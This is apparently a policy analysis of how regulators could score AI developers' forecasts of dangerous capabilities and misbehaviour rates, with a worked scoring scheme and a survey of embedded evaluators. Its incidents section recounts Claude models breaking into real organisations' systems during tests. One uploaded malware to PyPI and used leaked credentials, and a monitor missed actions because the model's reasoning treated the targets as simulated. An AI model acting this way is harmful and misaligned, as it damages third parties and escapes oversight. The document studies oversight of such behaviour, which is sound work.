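METR gives an example of a tier that would be easier to assess. A model reaches it when, with the best available methods, it can solve half of the cybersecurity challenges that take a median human expert eight hours. People could still disagree about which challenges to include, but there would be much less to dispute than with OpenAI's second tier, which requires a model to give small organisations "substantial capability uplift".

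Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that the Office is enforcing rules using definitions it has little power over. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make companies disclose choices such as when to stop testing, without dictating those choices. This would help outsiders understand a forecast, but a company could still choose a definition that suited it. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* found that companies' evaluations of biological risk are hard to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. Two companies that forecast reaching their next biological tier in 2028 may be predicting quite different things.

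Timelines also pose a statistical problem, because some of the outcomes will always lie in the future. Suppose a company forecasts when it will reach each of 20 tiers, giving an accurate 80% interval of 8 to 32 months each time, and its uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. After a year it should have reached about six tiers, two of them in less than eight months. A regulator who looked only at those six would count two misses, or a third, even though only a fifth of all 20 outcomes should eventually fall outside their intervals. The regulator would also wrongly conclude that the company tends to forecast too late.

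A fixed date avoids this. The same forecasts imply about a 30% chance of reaching each tier within 12 months, and after 12 months the regulator can score all 20 with the Brier score, including those for tiers that were not reached. The first blank in METR's template, for the probability of passing a tier within a given number of months, is therefore the easiest part to score.

The record would still grow slowly. A company that gave one such probability a year for each of the four main risks (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation) would need five years to make 20 forecasts. Those forecasts would not be independent, because one unexpectedly strong model could pass several tiers at once.

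### What companies have published

OpenAI describes its tiers without giving dates for reaching them. It sets out three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. It lists none for harmful manipulation and calls its approach to that risk "exploratory". The Code requires timelines only for risks that have tiers. OpenAI may have given the AI Office estimates in the full version of its framework, but outsiders have no estimated range to compare with what happens.

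Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "alert thresholds" to warn that a model may reach a critical level of ability before Google next assesses it. This implies a forecast that a model below the alert threshold will stay below the critical level until the next assessment. The forecast would clearly be wrong if a model reached the critical level without setting off an alert, but Google doesn't attach a probability to the forecast.

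False alarms would be harder to count. After an alert, Google may decide that the model is still far from the critical level and change the threshold. This could be reasonable, but an outsider would need a record of every alert and every change to know whether the thresholds worked. A developer could also avoid misses by setting the thresholds very low.

*Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, compared companies' frameworks with the Code. However, Anthropic's framework dated from May 2025 and OpenAI's from April, before the final Code appeared that July, so they don't show how either company interprets the timeline rule. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies' safety practices, gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and put OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because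 of its broader set of tests. Such tests measure what a model can do now, and a company could run excellent ones and still forecast its next model badly.

### Pooled forecasts

On 27 March 2026 the Code's signatories discussed making forecasts together once or twice a year, with the results pooled and anonymised. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to make predictions more accurate, gave a presentation. The Code already allows companies to take joint forecasts into account in their own estimates.

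Pooling companies' forecasts can improve accuracy because some of their errors cancel out. Suppose each company's forecast of a date has a typical error of 10 months, made up of an 8-month error of its own and a 6-month error that all the companies share (the two combine as √(8² + 6²) = 10). Averaging five companies' forecasts reduces the typical error to √(8²/5 + 6²), or about 7 months. Adding more companies cannot reduce it below 6 months. The shared error matters for AI because nearly all forecasters underestimated the progress of 2025 and 2026.

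Companies might also be more candid if their forecasts were anonymous. A developer that expects to reach a dangerous tier in nine months may not want competitors or investors to know, and may fear that regulators will single it out. Anonymity reduces those worries, though not completely when only a few companies take part. If five companies publish their average forecast, each can use its own forecast to work out the average of the other four.

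Publishing only the average means that nobody can hold a company to account for its own forecast. Suppose one company estimates a 90% chance that somebody will pass a tier within a year, and the other four estimate 30%. The published average is 42%. If somebody does pass the tier, the public can't tell which company gave the higher forecast, and the other four don't have to explain their lower ones. A company that put little effort into its forecast would also face few consequences, because its forecast makes up only a fifth of the average.

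The AI Office could collect each company's forecast by name but publish only the average, which would keep the forecasts anonymous to the public and still let the office score each company privately. It would first have to write one question for all the companies, because an average of dates for reaching five differently defined tiers would mean very little. The companies would also have to answer before seeing the average, or they might copy it.

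The signatories met again on 17 July. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* summarises the meeting without mentioning forecasts. The AI Office presented ways to support risk assessments with data on how people use released models. Such data could provide the rates of misbehaviour in production needed to check forecasts like OpenAI's.

### California's and New York's laws

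California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and, before releasing a new model, a report summarising their assessment of it. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state and send it regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The law does not require them to forecast when a model will reach some level of ability or how often it will misbehave. The state's attorney general enforces the penalties, which the website TensorFeed puts at a maximum of $1 million per violation.

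The law also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. A wrong forecast made in good faith is therefore unlikely to breach the law if the developer had sound reasons for it. If a company publishes an estimate that its models have a 10% chance of gaining some dangerous ability within a year, and they gain it in eight months, the estimate wasn't necessarily false, because events with a 10% chance sometimes happen.

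The company would be in more trouble if it had published 10% as its own view while its staff privately estimated 60%. The 10% would then be misleading, and the law's whistleblower protections make the private figure more likely to come out. A company that believed its 10% but had done no analysis would be somewhere in between, because it acted in good faith but perhaps not reasonably. It might not qualify for the exception, but the state would still have to show that the statement was materially false or misleading. The federal safe harbour for company forecasts is broader, since it protects even careless ones.

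A record of past forecasts could help settle what was reasonable. If 12 of a company's last 20 outcomes had fallen outside its 80% intervals, the company would struggle to defend another interval of the same width. But SB 53 doesn't require companies to build such a record, and they can avoid accusations of publishing misleading intervals by not publishing any.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version prohibited developers from knowingly making false or materially misleading statements in the documents it required, so a careless but honest forecast could not have breached it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. The amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The amended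 act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. If New York applies California's test, a forecast will have to be reasonable as well as honest.

The federal government could still override both laws. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't override a state law by itself. That would take an act of Congress or a court ruling. When OpenAI announced its framework in May 2026, it still listed California's law among the requirements the framework was meant to address.

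## A worked scheme for AI developers, and its weak points

A regulator could assemble a scheme for AI developers from existing methods. OpenAI has shown how to forecast misbehaviour rates before release, bank supervisors know how to count outcomes that fall outside a forecast range, and the interval score penalises both needlessly wide intervals and overconfident ones. The scheme below is an illustration that nobody has adopted, and most of its numbers were chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

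### The filing and the score

An outside body keeps a list of 40 kinds of misbehaviour, each with fixed instructions for the AI model that will grade replies. Once a developer has committed to a release, the body draws 20 kinds at random. At least a day before the release, the developer submits an 80% interval for the rate of each kind drawn, with a 10% chance that the true rate is above the interval and a 10% chance that it is below. The body then grades 700,000 random replies from the second and third weeks after release. If the developer leaves out an interval, the body enters a deliberately poor forecast in its place.

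Suppose the developer's previous model made false claims about finished work in 30 of every 100,000 replies, and the developer forecasts 10 to 40 for the new one. The body's baseline is an interval around the old rate, wide enough to have covered 80% of past changes between models. If that is a factor of 2.5 either way, the baseline is 12 to 75. The body applies the interval score to the natural logarithm of each rate.

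| Measured rate per 100,000 | Developer's score (10 to 40) | Baseline's score (12 to 75) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.39 | 1.83 |
| 50 | 3.62 | 1.83 |
| 100 | 10.55 | 4.71 |

Lower scores are better, so the developer beats the baseline only in the first case. If the measured rate is zero, the body could add half a case to each count, as Williams and colleagues do. Zero cases in 700,000 replies would then become a rate of 0.07 per 100,000.

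The body publishes both average scores, along with the number of misses above and below the intervals. It needs the scores to detect padding and the counts to detect overconfidence. Suppose the developer's uncertainty about each logarithm follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Honest 80% intervals then have an expected score of about 3.5σ. If the developer doubled their width, 99% of outcomes would fall inside, but the expected score would worsen to 5.2σ. An equally well-informed developer whose stated 80% intervals covered only 60% of outcomes would have an expected score of 3.9σ. That is only about 0.4σ worse than the honest score, and luck typically moves an average of twenty scores by about 0.6σ, so the score from one release would seldom reveal the overconfidence.

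### How often the count is wrong

The regulator acts when a developer has eight or more misses out of twenty. If misses are independent, an honest developer reaches that threshold about 3% of the time, and a developer whose true coverage is 60% reaches it about 58% of the time.

But one fault in a developer's simulator could affect all twenty forecasts, and Williams and colleagues attribute some of their own results to a fixed bias in their simulator. Suppose an honest developer has a shared fault in one release out of ten, and each interval's chance of missing is 65% in that release and 15% in the other nine. The average is still 20%, so the stated level is correct in the long run. But the twenty intervals now give only about as much information about the developer's average miss rate as five or six independent ones, and the chance of eight or more misses rises from 3% to 10%.

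It is better to wait for a second bad release than to raise the threshold to 15 misses, which is what it would take to bring the false alarm rate back below 3%. With that threshold, the test would catch a developer with 60% coverage and independent misses less than 0.2% of the time. The table assumes that the shared fault adds 50 percentage points to either developer's chance of a miss, and that it occurs independently in each release.

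| Developer | Eight or more misses in one release | Eight or more in at least two of four releases |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, independent misses | 3% | 0.6% |
| Honest, with a shared fault | 10% | 6% |
| 60% coverage, independent misses | 58% | 80% |
| 60% coverage, with a shared fault | 46% | 62% |

A developer that used the same faulty simulator for four releases in a row would fail more often than this. The later misses would not be bad luck, because the developer could have found the fault after the first one.

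### What should follow from the misses

The mildest consequence is a public explanation, like the open letters from the Governor of the Bank of England. It does little harm to a developer that was unlucky, so the regulator can demand one after a single bad release. The developer would have a reason to study its errors, but also to find good excuses, and the public might stop reading after a few letters.

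Requiring more testing takes up the developer's staff time. It is most useful for the behaviours whose intervals missed, because the cause may be fixable, as OpenAI thinks it was for calculator hacking. Developers would have a reason to check their simulators before release. They could also avoid the extra tests by stating very wide intervals, so a score well behind the baseline should trigger the same requirement.

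A safety margin that grows with past misses would weaken the incentive to be overconfident. Suppose a developer may release a model only if the upper end of its interval for false claims is below 50 per 100,000, so an interval of 10 to 40 would pass. If only 60% of the developer's earlier outcomes fell inside its 80% intervals, the regulator could widen the new interval by enough to have brought past coverage up to 80%. If errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the interval becomes 1.52 times as wide on that scale, and the regulator treats 10 to 40 as about 7 to 57, which fails. Understating uncertainty would gain the developer nothing in the long run, but a developer desperate to release a model now might accept a wider margin later, as banks short of capital accepted the risk of a higher multiplier. The regulator also needs a long record to set the margin. Even if misses are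 independent, 12 hits out of 20 are consistent with true coverage anywhere from 36% to 81%.

Delaying the next release is a much stronger threat, and it would encourage developers to pad their intervals or argue that a new model is only a minor update. It can also keep a worse model in use. When Anthropic recreated one of its cybersecurity incidents as a test, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, versus roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Holding back the newer models because of bad forecasts for Mythos 5 would have made little sense. A delay is easier to justify when the new model's own stretched interval crosses a safety limit.

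Fines would sometimes punish honest developers for bad luck. With a $10 million fine for eight or more misses, an honest developer would pay an average of about $0.3 million per release, or $1 million with the shared fault, and a developer with 60% coverage would pay $5.8 million. But the eighth miss would trigger the whole fine, and further misses would add nothing. A flat fine for every miss would remove that jump but lead developers to ignore the stated level, so a fine for poor forecasts should rise with the interval score. Any large fine would also cause disputes over graders and definitions. It would be safer to reserve the largest fines for late filings, altered records and withheld conversations, which depend little on luck.

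### Failures too rare to forecast

Some serious failures are so rare that a regulator could learn nothing about them from twenty intervals. If a failure occurs independently with probability p in each use, the chance of seeing none in N uses is (1 − p)ᴺ, or approximately e⁻ᵖᴺ. This falls to 5% when pN is about 3, so after N uses without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/N.

Ruling out a failure rate of one in ten million thus takes about 30 million uses without a failure. A simulation of 200,000 replies without a failure rules out only rates above 1.5 per 100,000, which is 150 times as high. Thirty million uses are also enough only if the developer recognises every failure. If its monitoring catches only half of them, the developer needs 60 million uses.

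A popular service could reach these numbers soon after release, but by then the failures would be happening to real people. If one use in ten million failed, a service with 100 million uses a day would have about ten failures a day. Extrapolating from test queries, as in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, can provide an earlier estimate. The paper suggests refining such forecasts as new evidence arrives. The outside body could therefore ask for a new forecast at each tenfold increase in use and score it against the failures that followed. For the rarest failures, it would have to rely on reports of individual incidents.

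### Deciding what counts as an incident

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during hacking tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In the worst case, Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

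The number of incidents depends on the rule for counting them. In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a real target. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) treats another case separately because the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access.

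| What the rule counts | Number |
|---|---|
| Cases among these that happened in customers' use | 0 |
| Incidents in the July disclosure | 3 |
| Incidents in the September assessment | 4 |
| Those four and the UK institute's case | 5 |
| Separate test runs in the September assessment | 7 |

A rate would be even less certain. Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, or roughly two per 100,000. It later searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found the same four incidents, or fewer than one per 100 million. The second search included much work in which a break-in was unlikely, so neither figure is the chance of a break-in during a typical hacking test.

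The stated cause of an incident can change too. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had said they believed they were in a simulation. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. Under a rule that counted only misaligned behaviour, the total would have been zero in July and at least three in September. The resolution rule should therefore depend on what a model did, such as entering a system without its owner's permission, rather than on why it did so.

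Detection also depended on how hard the company looked. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth incident. The company found them in August while gathering material for METR. Automatic monitoring doesn't fully solve this problem. One of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions with the reasoning included and about 50% without it.

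A fine for each incident would give companies a reason to stop looking. Anthropic could have ended its search after the first 141,000 transcripts, and outsiders might never have learned of the fourth case. To prevent this, a regulator has to make concealment more expensive, on average, than disclosure. If a reported incident costs $1 million and an unreported one has a 10% chance of being discovered, the fine for concealment must exceed $10 million. The regulator could also require a fixed search and plant fake incidents in the records. A company that found 18 of 20 planted incidents would show that it was looking, although real incidents might be harder to recognise.

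### Who could hold and check the forecasts

The outside body needs almost no access to ensure that a forecast isn't altered. The developer could send it a sealed copy and publish a digital fingerprint of the file, which would no longer match if anyone changed a number. To check the outcome, the outside body would need access to users' conversations, or at least permission to run the grader on a random sample of them inside the company's systems.

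Outside researchers now work inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. The team has six researchers with company laptops and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic can't veto the team's reports, but it can remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

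Those removals can still be extensive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, although METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. The scheme needs only a few numbers for each behaviour, which would reveal little about how a company builds its models. The contract should bar the company from redacting the intervals, measured rates and scores.

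OpenAI gives its assessors less. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project whose staff OpenAI must approve. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though its complete findings go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Six weeks would barely cover one filing and the measurement three weeks after release, and neither project is long enough to build a record of several releases.

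NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a critic's complaint that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to staff. OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. These limits matter a great deal for finding unknown problems but less for checking a rate under fixed rules. A more serious gap for the scheme is that its forecasts concern ordinary users, while OpenAI's first assessments, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), focus on models during training and internal use.

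Assessors also depend on the companies for access. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but developers give it access to their models and let it use them for free. An assessor has some reason to be lenient if it expects the company to decide whether to invite it back. A government institute doesn't have that problem if the law guarantees its access, but it may have its own interest in the outcome. The UK institute, for example, would have had a conflict of interest if it had been asked to rule on the incident in its own test.

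It is probably best to split the work, with a government institute choosing the questions, holding the forecasts and settling disputes, while embedded assessors measure the rates. An outside record would also make it harder for a company to tell different audiences different things. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the public version of an August document, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it said a speed-up of more than two was plausible. A developer that had lodged an interval would be scored on that interval, whatever it had told the press.

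### Scoring the evaluators

Evaluators also publish ranges, most of which are hard to score. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of AI ability had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8 and reports that other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR added that it wouldn't be surprised by a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3. METR attached no probability to that wider range, but Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) calls it a confidence interval.

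Nobody will ever measure the true speed-up directly, so none of these ranges can be marked as a hit or a miss. METR could instead forecast something that follows from its estimate, such as the index score of Anthropic's best model six months later. If progress continued at the estimated pace, the score should be near the middle of the forecast. A miss would show either that the estimate was wrong or that the pace had changed, so METR would need to state how much of the forecast interval's width came from uncertainty about each.

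Evaluators could also submit intervals for the developer's twenty misbehaviour rates before seeing the developer's intervals. The public would learn whether outsiders with internal access forecast better than the company does. An evaluator shouldn't measure the rates it has forecast, for the same reason that a developer shouldn't. At OpenAI, one assessor could forecast while another ran the grader.

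Claims without numbers need different treatment. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or falsify developers' safety claims. One claim Apollo will assess at OpenAI is that models have not attempted to subvert their developers' intentions during internal use. A single clear case would disprove this, but a search of N samples that found no attempts would support only an upper bound of about 3/N on the rate of attempts, adjusted for those the search would have missed. An evaluator that reported this bound could be held to it when someone ran a better search.

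### Objections and replies

Cost is the easiest objection to quantify. Grading 700,000 replies for 20 behaviours means 14 million gradings per release. At one cent each, that would be $140,000, which is little for a large developer, and the body could reduce it by grading fewer replies for common behaviours. If a behaviour occurs 250 times in 100,000 replies, those replies, one seventh of the full sample, are enough to measure its rate with a typical sampling error of about 6%. Staff may cost more. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, for one question at one company. The scheme repeats the same measurements, so later releases should need less work.

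Small developers would be at a disadvantage even if somebody else paid. A behaviour with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would appear about 70 times in 700,000 replies, with a typical sampling error of 12%. A company with only 50,000 replies to sample would see about five cases, with an error of 45%, and would have to state wider intervals. The regulator could remove much of this disadvantage by comparing each company with a baseline that has the same sampling error. It could also ask small companies about fewer and more common behaviours, or exempt them until their models reached some level of use or ability.

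False reassurance is harder to deal with. A company could build an excellent record on twenty familiar behaviours and then release a model with a dangerous new one. Anthropic's pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment as severe as that in the cybersecurity incidents, partly because the company had never tested models on an exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signals about whether it was real. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that tests of the finished model come too late for failures that arise earlier in development. The regulator can also require forecasts before internal use, and refuse to relax a safety limit because a developer forecasts well. It can't stop the public from taking a good score as proof of safety, and that risk would grow if companies advertised their scores.

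The scheme would also encourage companies to focus on whatever graders can count. They might move staff from studying strange and poorly understood behaviour to improving forecasts of harassment rates. Drawing questions at random doesn't help if the list of 40 contains only familiar problems. The body could replace several questions before every release and have assessors run an open-ended search for behaviours that nobody had listed. It could then publish their findings beside the score, as Williams and colleagues recommend when they make the search for missing categories part of checking a forecast. Some effort would still shift towards what can be counted, because only the score would be a number. That is a good reason to keep the penalties for poor forecasts modest and to pay for the open-ended search separately.
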